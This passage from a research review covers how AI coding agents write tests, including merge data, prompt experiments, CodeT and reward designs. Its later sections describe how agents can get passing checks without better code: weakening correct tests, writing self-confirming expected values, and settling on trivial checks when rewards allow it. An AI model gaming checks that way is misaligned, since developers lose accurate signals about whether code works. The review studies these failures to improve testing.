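| their average coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| their average coverage with those changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| pull requests whose coverage rose | 23 (36%) | 136 (22%) |

The agents' test changes therefore raised the coverage of new code in only 159 of the 1,877 pull requests, or 8.5%. Most of the others contained no test changes. In Java, another reason is that existing tests already ran every added line in 42% of the 64 pull requests with test changes. Coverage could rise only in the other 37, and it did in 23 of them.

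That explanation doesn't work for Python, where only 8% had already reached full coverage. Among the Python pull requests that changed tests without raising coverage, 75% added new tests, but the new tests ran none of the added lines that existing tests had missed.

Dipongkor and colleagues leave the reason open, but many of the changed files were probably never loaded during the tests. Python normally runs a file's import lines when another program loads the file, yet in their data the tests missed 58% of the import lines that agents added. The tests may have been for other code, or they may have stopped early because something was missing from the researchers' set-up. If they stopped early for that reason, the agents' tests were better than the coverage figures suggest.

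Code that handles errors got the least testing. Existing tests missed 86% of added lines in error-handling blocks in Java and 81% in Python. The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, and the Python figure isn't far above the 73% missed across all added Python lines.

Dipongkor and colleagues warn that their results cover only merged work in repositories they could build. The Java repositories in particular were small, with a median of 29,000 lines of code compared with 102,000 in the full set.

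Milanese and colleagues found much lower coverage for Java. In a typical repository, the whole test suite ran 51.3% of the lines added by merged, agent-supported pull requests that changed both code and tests. The nearest equivalent figure from Dipongkor and colleagues is 86.1%. The two measures are defined similarly, so the gap is probably due mainly to the projects studied. AIDev's curated repositories all have more than 100 stars, while the median repository in Milanese and colleagues' dataset has three. Human-authored pull requests in the Milanese study reached 48.1%, too close to the agent figure to establish a difference.

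Neither study planted faults to see whether the tests would fail, so these figures don't show whether any assertion checked the lines that ran.

### Assertions, mocks and smells

Milanese and colleagues also examined 397,021 new test methods for an explicit oracle, meaning an assertion, a declared exception that the code should raise, or a check on how the code used a mock. They found none in 6.4% of the test methods from agent-supported pull requests, compared with 10.6% of those from human-authored ones.

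The 6.4% could overestimate or underestimate the share of tests that check nothing. It includes legitimate tests whose assertions are in a helper function. People's tests call helpers more often, which accounts for some of the difference between the groups. But the count treats any assertion as a real check, so it misses tests that only assert a constant.

In most other respects, agents' and people's new tests were nearly the same. Within a project, agents' tests averaged 12.1 lines and people's 12.5, and tests of equal length had about 2.4 assertions in both groups. However, *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents wrote longer tests with more assertions, based on 2,232 test-related commits in AIDev. That study pooled projects for some of its analyses, so part of its result may reflect which projects developers use agents in.

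Agents differed more from people in their work on existing tests. Among pull requests of the same size, agent-supported ones were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test and 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one. An agent can therefore have a high presence rate while leaving old tests out of date. Edits removed the test's oracle altogether in 0.79% of the test methods that agents modified and 0.49% of those that people modified, and most of these cases were in a few projects.

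Hora and Robbes studied mocks in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories with configuration files for agents. Agents added a mock in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% of other commits that did so. The difference remained within repositories where agents were very active, with medians of 36% and 28%, but was negligible in those with only 10 to 49 agent commits.

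These figures don't show that agents mock too much. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". The method was accurate in 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand, but it can't distinguish legitimate mocks from mocks of the function under test. Larger commits also have more places where a mock could appear, and the comparison doesn't adjust for commit size. Milanese and colleagues adjusted for test length and detected no difference in Java, though their estimate was imprecise.

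Some researchers count *test smells*, patterns in test code that make it harder to read or maintain, such as a series of assertions with nothing to show which one failed. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests introduced somewhat fewer smells when adding tests and somewhat more when modifying them. Both results were borderline, and neither appeared when the researchers compared individual tests.

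*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) gives agents' tests a higher score than people's tests for the variety of edge cases (0.62 against 0.32), but also a higher flakiness rate (0.41 against 0.30). The researchers parsed the tests without running them, so the flakiness rates estimate risk from the form of the code and don't measure how many tests gave inconsistent results.

### Merging as a judgement of the tests

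If maintainers valued agents' tests, one might expect them to merge pull requests with tests more often. Haque and colleagues found little sign of this:

| Agent | Merged, without tests | Merged, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% |

Dipongkor and colleagues' counts show a gap in the other direction. Maintainers merged 62% of the code changes that came with test changes and 77% of those that came without. The tests themselves probably explain little of this gap. Pull requests with tests tend to be much larger (for Copilot, a median of 323 changed lines, compared with 49 without tests), and larger changes give a reviewer more to object to. The mix of agents also affects the totals.

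Developers may merge a pull request without reviewing its tests. Half of Codex's closed pull requests with tests were open for less than a minute, and the developer who started the agent may have been the only person to see the code. METR's separate score for inadequate tests came closer to measuring what maintainers think of an agent's tests.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and also ran the accompanying tests on the original code. For 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests passed on the original code too. Those tests may have helped confirm that the new code still gave the right answers, but they couldn't show that it was faster. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement the researchers were looking for, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. The researchers found no association between including a test and whether a fix was merged.

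## Experiments that ask agents for tests

To find out whether writing a test makes an agent's code better, an experiment can give one agent the same tasks under different instructions about testing, then grade the code with hidden tests. Counting tests in pull requests can't answer this question, because developers decide which agent gets which task and what it has to deliver. In two large experiments from 2026, asking for tests didn't make the code measurably more correct, though neither experiment could rule out a small benefit.

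### Six models and 500 bugs

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents fixing the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests grade each fix. They analysed 3,000 baseline runs, in which six models each attempted every bug once, and compared some of them with 2,000 runs under revised prompts.

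Every model worked in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that only lets a model run shell commands. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases, but nothing enforces this. The researchers counted any new Python file the agent wrote with a typical test name, such as `test_fix.py`, as a test file. They also counted the assertions and *value-revealing prints* in those files. A value-revealing print displays a computed value instead of a fixed message. The last two columns are averages over the bugs for which the agent wrote a test file.

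| Model | Bugs solved | Bugs with a new test file | Assertions per bug | Value-revealing prints per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | not analysed | not analysed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

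GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 12 bugs, too few to analyse the files' contents. The number was three, or 0.6%, in an earlier version of the paper, so figures from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

GPT-5.2 solved 42 more bugs than Kimi K2 Thinking while writing almost no test files. This comparison does not show whether test files help, because the two models also differ in training and general ability. An agent that writes no test files may still test its work by running the project's existing tests or typing a short check into the shell.

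Comparing solved and unsolved bugs within one model controls for differences between models, but not between bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 85% of the bugs it solved and 80% of those it didn't. The tests may have helped, or the agent may have reached the testing stage more often when the work was going well. But in the earlier version's figures, all five models that regularly wrote tests produced more test files per bug on the unsolved bugs, probably because hard bugs take more attempts.

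### Test files that mostly print

The five models' test files contained 8,796 assertions and 44,196 value-revealing prints, or about one assertion and five or six prints per file. Most of the prints (70% to 78%, depending on the model) showed a concrete value, such as a function's result. The rest mainly reported errors or whether an operation had succeeded.

When a test prints a value, the agent reads the output in its next step and judges whether it is correct. That can work well while the agent is fixing the bug, but a file that only prints doesn't meet Ponytail's version 4 wording. The averages don't show how many files had no assertions.

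Chen and colleagues also sorted the assertions by form. The shares below pool the five models.

| What the assertion requires | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| an exact value | `assert output == expected` | 57% |
| some property of the result | `assert key in mapping` | 20% |
| that the result exists, is true or has the right type | `assert x is not None` | 18% |
| a range, an approximate value or a particular error | `assert 0 <= score <= 1` | 5% |

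Exact comparisons were the most common form for every model, at 52% to 60%. They can be strong checks, but the table's first row would also include the self-confirming `assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]`. The researchers didn't run these assertions on faulty programs, so the table doesn't measure their kill rate.

### Changing the prompt

The researchers then told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new, runnable test file, separate from the project's existing tests. This is close to Ponytail's rule, except that it applied to every bug. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. For those two models, they also removed the standard recommendation to test edge cases.

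| Model | New instruction | Bugs with a test file, before and after | Bugs solved, before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test | 12, 478 | 359, 359 | 27 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test | 310, 489 | 371, 366 | 17 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 488, 151 | 317, 304 | 43 | 56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 442, 73 | 300, 291 | 48 | 57 |

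The share of bugs on which a model switched as instructed ranged from 36.8% for Gemini to 93.2% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's share was low because it had already been writing test files for 310 bugs. When asked for tests, it wrote them for 184 of the other 190. Both Gemini and GPT-5.2 wrote test files for more than 95% of bugs when asked. Telling models not to write test files worked less well, since Kimi still wrote them for 30% of bugs and DeepSeek for 15%.

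So getting an agent to write a test file seems easy. A presence rate could still be lower than 95%, because the 95% figure would also include files that the agent later deleted or that didn't run.

The number of solved bugs changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved the same number both times, but it solved 27 new bugs and no longer solved 27 others. Those changes aren't necessarily due to the tests, because models often get different results when they repeat a task. Kimi wrote a test file both times for 148 bugs, and its result still changed on 24 of them (16%). On the 340 bugs where it stopped writing a test file, its result changed on 73 (21%). The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but many of the changes would probably have happened with an unchanged prompt.

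The effect on cost was clearer. GPT-5.2 used 9% more input tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) and 20% more output tokens to solve the same number of bugs. Gemini's costs didn't change significantly. Without most of their test files, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer bugs, while DeepSeek used 33% fewer and solved 9 fewer. Whether the savings are worth it depends on how much an unsolved bug matters and whether the drops in solved bugs were due to chance.

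### How large an effect could go unnoticed

The results don't rule out a moderate effect from tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 percentage points fewer solved bugs to 1.2 points more for Kimi, and from 2.8 points fewer to 2.8 more for GPT-5.2.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores bugs with the same result under both prompts and checks whether the rest split more unevenly between gains and losses than chance would explain. With 54 changed results, as for GPT-5.2, the split would have to be at least 35 to 19 to be significant, and more uneven still after a correction for making four comparisons. On a rough calculation from the numbers of changed results, the true effect would need to be about 4 to 7 percentage points, or 20 to 35 bugs, for this design to detect it four times out of five. The experiment would most likely miss an effect as small as one extra fix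 per 50 bugs.

The two models that stopped writing most of their tests both solved fewer bugs. Together they failed on 113 bugs they had previously solved and solved 91 they had previously failed on. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that test files or scripts were helping them.

Looking only at the bugs where DeepSeek dropped its test file doesn't reliably strengthen the case, because this selects bugs by what the agent did. DeepSeek lost 49 of those bugs and gained 28, which would be significant by itself. But it had originally solved 63% of them, compared with 41% of the 54 bugs for which it wrote no test file either time. On those 54, it gained 11 and lost 3. A group with a high or low solve rate on the first attempt tends to move closer to the average on the second.

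The earlier version of the paper looked for bugs on which tests might matter most. It found eight that one model solved only when told to write tests and another stopped solving when told not to. Chance would produce about five such overlaps if every bug's result were equally likely to change, and probably more because borderline bugs change more often than others. The eight were mostly small errors with clear reproduction steps and a precise expected result. Tests may help with such bugs, but eight cases are too few to establish that.

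The prompt comparison holds the model and the bugs fixed, so it is much more informative than the comparison of six models. But each model attempted each bug only once per prompt, and some baseline runs used different software releases or routes to the model. Chen and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

The benchmark could also hide a benefit of writing tests. Epoch AI found that some bugs in SWE-bench Verified have overly restrictive hidden tests, so a good fix fails under either prompt. An agent's test could also lead it to handle an edge case that the hidden tests don't cover, which would improve the fix without raising the score.

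### Telling an agent how to test

In Luu's Zstd experiment, the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, had to write the whole implementation in Rust, a much larger task than fixing one bug. There were 26 prompt conditions, most of which named one testing or proof technique, and four skills with longer advice. Each condition had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at extra-high effort. The score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

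No condition did much better than the rest, and the default, which gave no advice on testing, scored well above average. A joke condition, "Make no mistakes", scored slightly above the default, although Luu couldn't distinguish its runs from default runs at any level of detail. This indicates how noisy the scores are. If around half the runs pass, two groups of 80 runs have to differ by about 15 percentage points before the difference is clear, and with 30 conditions some will score near the top by luck.

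Luu predicted beforehand, with 55% confidence, that test-driven development would do worse than average. It did, both in this experiment and in a second one based on the specification for IMAP, an email protocol. Agents had at least one failing test before writing much of the program in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none under the default. But few worked in the small steps the method calls for, writing one test and then just enough code to pass it. The agents' extra tests still tended to avoid the hard cases.

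The request to use Rust's built-in test framework, which agents use anyway, was the closest to a plain request for more tests. It doubled the number of tests at medium effort and raised it by a quarter at extra-high effort, but the code was no more correct. The extra tests rarely reached the risky behaviour, and just as many runs had tests with wrong expected results.

In the mutation-testing condition, agents mostly wrote ordinary tests and occasionally altered something. They rarely did real mutation testing, which should have been a good way to expose weak checks. The result is therefore evidence about a short instruction and provides little evidence about the technique.

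Agents also had trouble checking their work independently. Differential testing compares two implementations on the same inputs. Agents did something like it in 135 of 160 runs, but never built two full implementations. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same thing twice, with the bug in both versions. In another condition, agents audited their finished code. In 151 of 160 runs they claimed to have found a problem and changed the code, but the condition scored about the same as the default overall. Agents often repeated their original mistake during the audit.

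The palindromic tests missed the unreversed bit streams because a palindrome is the same in both directions. Luu wrote a short skill that told agents to list likely mistakes before coding and, for each one, to find a check whose result would change if the mistake were present. It recommended asymmetric examples. The skill got the highest score of any condition, but not because agents did better on bit reversal. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as risky, worked out the answer independently and audited the code, but still used a palindrome to test it.

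Test-driven agents, like the Verus agents, were also more likely than the default agents to test with four identical streams. Luu couldn't establish why.

A test can also miss an arithmetic error if its input is badly chosen. One Zstd calculation is `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, and many agents wrote `|` instead of the last `+`. The `|` operator combines two numbers bit by bit, which gives the same result as addition only when they have no 1 in the same position. A test with `byte2` equal to 0 passes on both versions. With `byte2` equal to 1, the correct result is 256 higher than the faulty one, so the test catches the bug.

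Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it randomised inputs. Most agents sent random bytes, which the program promptly rejected as invalid. Agents generated random data with a valid structure in only 10 of 160 runs, but half of those runs found real bugs.

An overall score can also make an instruction look better than it is when agents ignore it. One popular testing skill scored nearly as well as the default, but in 16 of its 160 runs the agent opened the skill file late or not at all, and all 16 passed every hidden test. In the runs where the skill influenced the agent, the score was below average. This doesn't prove that the skill did harm, because agents may skip the file when a run is already going well.

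### Choosing between solutions

Tests can also be useful when a program acts on their results automatically. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem, at least one is often right, and the difficulty is finding it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed letting the model's own tests help choose:

1. The model writes up to 100 solutions, or more for very hard problems.
2. In a separate request, it sees the problem with an empty function and writes assertions, up to 500 in total.
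3. A program runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Each group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT submits a solution from the group with the highest score.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a randomly chosen solution from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was right 47.0% of the time, while the solution CodeT chose was right 65.8% of the time. Agreement between solutions explains part of the gain, since a simpler method that picked a solution from the largest group with the same outputs reached 55.1%. The expected values in the model's tests evidently also helped, even though some were wrong.

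Multiplying the number of solutions in a group by the number of tests they pass matters when the largest group doesn't pass the most tests. For one problem, the function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. A group of 30 solutions that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while a group of 61 correct solutions passed 218. Ranking by tests alone would have put the wrong group first, but the correct group had the higher product, 13,298 to 6,780.

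The same rule can also select incorrect solutions. In another problem, the task was to add a list's first and last values, but the wording was ambiguous. Four solutions that added up the whole list passed 138 tests, and three correct ones passed 158. Multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests passed gave the incorrect group the higher score, 552 to 474.

CodeT relies on the assumption that wrong solutions are wrong in different ways, so they rarely agree by chance. A shared misunderstanding breaks that assumption. On 53 of the 164 problems, a weaker model, code-cushman-001, generated a correct solution but CodeT didn't put it in the top group. The researchers attributed about 80% of those cases to the model misunderstanding the problem. They call a test "toxic" if a generated solution passes it but the reference solution fails it. A self-confirming check is a toxic test delivered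 together with the solution that passes it.

The gains were small on hard problems, with accuracy on competition problems from a collection called APPS rising only from 1.8% to 2.2%. But good tests could identify correct solutions that a weaker model's own tests had missed. When code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for other models' solutions, those models' accuracy was 2 to 16 percentage points higher than with their own tests.

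With at most ten tests, CodeT scored 56.5% on HumanEval, achieving about half the improvement it got with 500 tests. This doesn't directly support asking for one check, because CodeT also had 100 solutions to compare, while an agent following Ponytail's rule normally delivers one solution.

Later work keeps the idea but uses the tests differently. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between solutions and tests to discard invalid tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) has a model write tests while looking at each candidate solution, then picks the candidate that passes the most tests in the combined pool. Its mathematical analysis requires the tests to be independent of one another, which is hard to guarantee when one model writes them all. When *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*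 (2026) reran CodeT for comparison, it allowed up to 500 tests per HumanEval problem but only 100 per longer contest problem, because generating them took so much compute.

### Repairing code after a failed test

When an agent has only one solution and its check fails, it can change the code, change the check or stop. Whether changing the code helps depends on how often a failure means that the code is wrong.

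In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had each of four models write a solution and ten tests for each problem, using only its description. If a test failed, the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output, and revised its code. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of repair on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests.

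| Model | First attempt | Repair with the benchmark's tests | Repair with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

Every model improved with correct tests and got worse with tests it wrote itself. On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the individual expected outputs were right, but only 45% to 59% of the sets of ten had no mistakes. One wrong expected output was enough to send a correct program for repair.

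The same tests do more harm when the model is usually right. Suppose 59% of test sets are valid, as for GPT-4o on HumanEval, and that the tests catch 90% of wrong programs. Suppose also that a correct program fails whenever its test set is invalid. Out of 100 programs:

| Correct programs | Correct programs that fail | Wrong programs that fail | Failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 37 | 9 | 80% |
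| 46 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The second row uses GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. GPT-4o's own tests did help on these problems. When the researchers told it only that its program had failed, its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds, mostly because it solved more problems of medium difficulty. None of the other three models improved overall, because their revisions broke too many correct solutions to easy problems.

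Models often did better with less feedback. On HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 2.4 percentage points when it was told only that a program had failed, and 9.7 points when it was also given the details of the failure. When a test is wrong, those details include the incorrect expected value, and a model that relies on that value will change working code to produce it.

The researchers also tried showing the models the values of variables as the program ran, without an expected result or a verdict. All four models did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points after two rounds, though results on the easier problems were mixed. This may help explain why the agents in the SWE-bench experiment printed so much. An agent that prints an intermediate value doesn't have to state what the value should be, so its own wrong answer can't mislead it in the same way.

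These experiments used 2024 models on short exercises, so current agents probably wouldn't show losses of the same size. Newer models write better tests, and an agent can investigate a failure before it edits anything. But tests can still raise false alarms by failing correct code, which also matters when tests are used to select fixes. The filter in SWT-Bench threw out four in five correct fixes.

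A model's tests can be invalid, and they can also be too easy on its own code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared two kinds of self-written tests with the official tests. Programs appeared up to 5% more accurate when the model supplied random inputs and a reference solution supplied the outputs, and up to 40% more accurate when the model wrote the outputs too. The models' programs still failed some of the tests the models had written, so those tests could catch errors.

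Having a stronger model write the tests may help. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that models had repaired after a change to a software interface, and used tests to decide which repairs to release. Tests by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of wrong procedures, against 7% for a separate test writer. Both used the same prompt, so instructions don't explain the gap. The paper attributes it to smaller models writing fewer valid tests. Adding an edge-case input stopped most of the wrong repairs that typical inputs had let through.

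Keeping the buggy code out of view should also help, since *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models write more tests that accept a bug when they are given the buggy code. CodeT avoided this by showing the model an empty function, and *TDD-Agent* (2026) avoids it by having the agent write its tests before the code. If a test fails, the agent can then revise the test, the code or both. This means a wrong expected value doesn't force the agent to change correct code, but it also lets the agent remove a failure by weakening a correct test.

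## How a check can be satisfied without better code

An agent can get a passing result without improving the program in several ways, which have different remedies. It can weaken a correct test, copy a mistake from its code into the expected value, choose a check that is too easy, or build the code around a check it can see.

### Expected values that repeat the code's mistake

Older test generators such as EvoSuite run a program, record what it returns and assert that it will return the same thing next time, so their tests treat existing mistakes as correct. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) used 24 Java repositories to examine whether language models did better. The models' expected values also mainly reflected what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do, but they had more potential to reveal faults than EvoSuite's.

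Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much seeing faulty code contributes to this. Eleven models wrote tests for 470 short programming tasks under five prompts. They counted a test as correct if it passed on the reference solution. The table averages the results over three collections of tasks. Its last column shows how often a correct test caught the faulty program used in the prompts.

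| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| description | 72% | 69% |
| description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| correct code | 62% | 64% |
| faulty code | 47% | 42% |

Far fewer tests were correct when faulty code was added to the description, but the share of faulty programs caught fell by only six percentage points. The models wrote several tests per task, so one good test could make up for bad ones. If an agent leaves only one check and that check is bad, there is no other test to make up for it.

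Huang and colleagues also found that models were less easily misled by their own code than by code from elsewhere. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered the share of correct tests by 8.5 percentage points when the model had written the code and by 17.1 points when it had not. The smaller drop is only limited reassurance, because a model that has misread the description may expect the wrong value whether or not it can see its code. Showing it the code would then make little difference. The results also varied widely between models.

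Newer models make the same kind of mistake. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They kept only faults that a model had caught with at least one test. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, using the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them.

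| Result on faulty code | Result on correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The first row contains the self-confirming tests, which were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that caught the fault. Depending on the project, 11% to 29% of the tests that passed on the faulty code were self-confirming.

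The procedure made these results more likely. The model had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code, so a test that caught the fault looked like one that needed repair. In one example, a planted fault in SciPy made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error. The figures therefore apply to systems that require a passing test, and a model that could report a suspected bug instead might do better. But many coding agents are under the same pressure to produce passing tests.

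When the researchers carried the faults and tests forward through later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the self-confirming tests still passed with their fault present at the end. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Developers' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. Whoever fixes the fault will see the generated test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

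### Working out the answer before the code

One remedy is to take the expected value from the specification before the code exists, as *TDD-Agent* does by writing its tests first. Results from Huang and colleagues support this, since models given only the description wrote almost as many correct tests as those also given correct code.

Even when the code already exists, a model can work out the expected value without seeing that code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) takes inputs on which a faulty program and a correct one behave differently, and has a model supply the expected results from the task description alone. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instead warns the agent, in its prompt for reviewing a finished fix, never to copy the expected answer from the current code's output. The prompt calls such copying the most common way for a wrong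 fix to survive review, but gives no figures.

Neither approach helps if the model has misread the specification. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents develop features in stages and grades each stage with hidden tests. When an agent's last self-test passed, the stage passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. In 161 groups of comparable attempts where some self-tests passed and others failed, the average success rate was 52.9% for attempts that passed their self-tests and 47.9% for those that failed, so self-test results barely predicted whether the code was right.

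Testing more of the specification didn't solve this. In 239 stages that started from sound code, the agent's checks exercised every criterion and passed, but the code failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54% of these cases, and a missed case or partial implementation explained another 24%.

In 18% of all failed stages in *FeatureArc*, the hidden tests didn't compile, mostly because the agent had used different names or types from the ones those tests required. An agent's self-test uses the agent's own names and types, so it can't reveal the mismatch.

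Passing tests were more informative on other benchmarks. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25% to 34% of mini-SWE-agent runs that passed a self-test did so with a fix that failed the hidden tests. Using a separate test writer helps, but some faulty fixes still pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study in which e-Otter++ wrote the tests and other models wrote the fixes. Of the initial fixes that passed those tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the withheld evaluation.

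### The cheapest check that earns full credit

A grader can encourage weak checks even when the model can write better ones. The table applies four scoring rules to the earlier `split_bill` checks and to `assert False`, which always fails. Every other check is paired with code that passes it, so the self-confirming check, the last one that passes, is paired with the version that drops the remainder.

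| Check | Any passing check | Any valid check | Kill rate alone | Kill rate if valid, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| list of shares isn't empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 cents, correct shares | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 cents, correct shares | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 101 cents, correct shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 cents, expects [33, 33, 33] | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
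| `assert False` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If any passing check earns a point, an agent has no reason to write more than `assert True`. Requiring validity removes the credit for the self-confirming check but can make good checks less attractive. If an agent is 90% sure of the right shares for 101 cents, a check that asserts those shares has an expected score of 0.9, while `assert True` always scores 1.

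Rewarding the kill rate alone has the opposite problem, because a check that fails on everything gets the maximum score. The combined rule fixes both problems. Under this rule, the 101-cent check has an expected score of 0.9 even with the agent's doubts, while the 90-cent check is certain to score 0.25.

The combined rule still depends on a correct reference and a good set of faulty programs. An agent that knows the four faults can write a check that catches those and little else. The rule can also penalize a reasonable check when the task leaves something open, such as who pays the extra cents.

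Keeping the faulty programs secret and varied makes the score harder to exploit. *OmniCode* (2026) counts a set of tests as successful only if it passes on the correct fix and fails on every bad one. Most of the bad fixes are failed attempts by Agentless, a bug-fixing agent. For Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash also creates bad fixes by adding a typical bug to the correct one.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes how a model that learns to plant bugs can drift toward unrealistic ones when unit tests provide the only reward. The paper's remedy is to anchor training to a reference set of bugs. A test writer trained on unrealistic bugs could get a high kill rate without becoming much better at catching real ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, recommends freezing the test writer and then evaluating it on new tasks, with errors from an independent source and code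 from other model families.

### Training a coder and a tester together

Some researchers train models to write code and tests together using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Their experiments show how the choice of reward affects the tests.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, in which one model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests for each problem. CURE uses the problem's existing tests to sort the solutions into right and wrong. A generated test that passes on every right solution earns a point for each wrong solution it rejects. Any other test loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts. On the five versions of `split_bill`, the 101-cent check would score 4, the 90-cent check 1, `assert True` 0 and the self-confirming check −1.

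This reward estimates how well a test separates a right solution from a wrong one. Let p be the probability that a generated test is valid, a the probability that a wrong solution passes a valid test, and b the probability that it passes an invalid one. The quantity to maximise is:

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the chance that the test passes the right solution and rejects the wrong one, and the second is the chance that it passes the wrong solution and rejects the right one. If μ is positive, choosing the solution that passes the most tests becomes more reliable as the number of tests grows. This assumes that the tests are independent and that a right solution always fails an invalid test.

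To see whether this design mattered, the researchers also trained a model with a simpler reward, which gave a test full credit if every correct solution passed it. Wrong solutions then passed 42.2% of valid tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE, and 14.7% of invalid tests, compared with 9.1% under CURE. So rewarding validity alone produced easier tests, but after 100 training steps the valid ones still rejected most wrong solutions. CURE's better result depended on existing tests of known quality, which an agent writing a check for new code doesn't have.

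*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained two separate models. The coder received more reward when its code passed tests, and the tester received more when its tests were valid and the code failed them. When the tester was rewarded only for validity, it converged on trivial tests. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable. Weighting the two equally scored best, at 7.14 on a measure combining test accuracy and mutation score, compared with 3.94 for difficulty alone.

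The researchers separated the models because they expected a single model to write easy tests for its own code. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because their single-model baseline was given only the problem description and so couldn't tailor its tests to its code. Separating the models also improved little on that baseline. For the largest models, average coding accuracy was 70.7% with two models and 70.4% with one. The separate tester's tests were valid slightly more often, but when scored on five tests they killed fewer mutants at all three model sizes.

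Letting the tester see the code helped in this experiment. When the tester couldn't see it, the smallest coder's accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7%. Huang and colleagues had found that seeing faulty code made tests worse. But *Code-A1*'s tester was trained to break the code, and the system replaced the tester's wrong expected values with output from a reference solution. An agent writing a check for its own new function has neither that training nor a reference solution.

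### Building to the test

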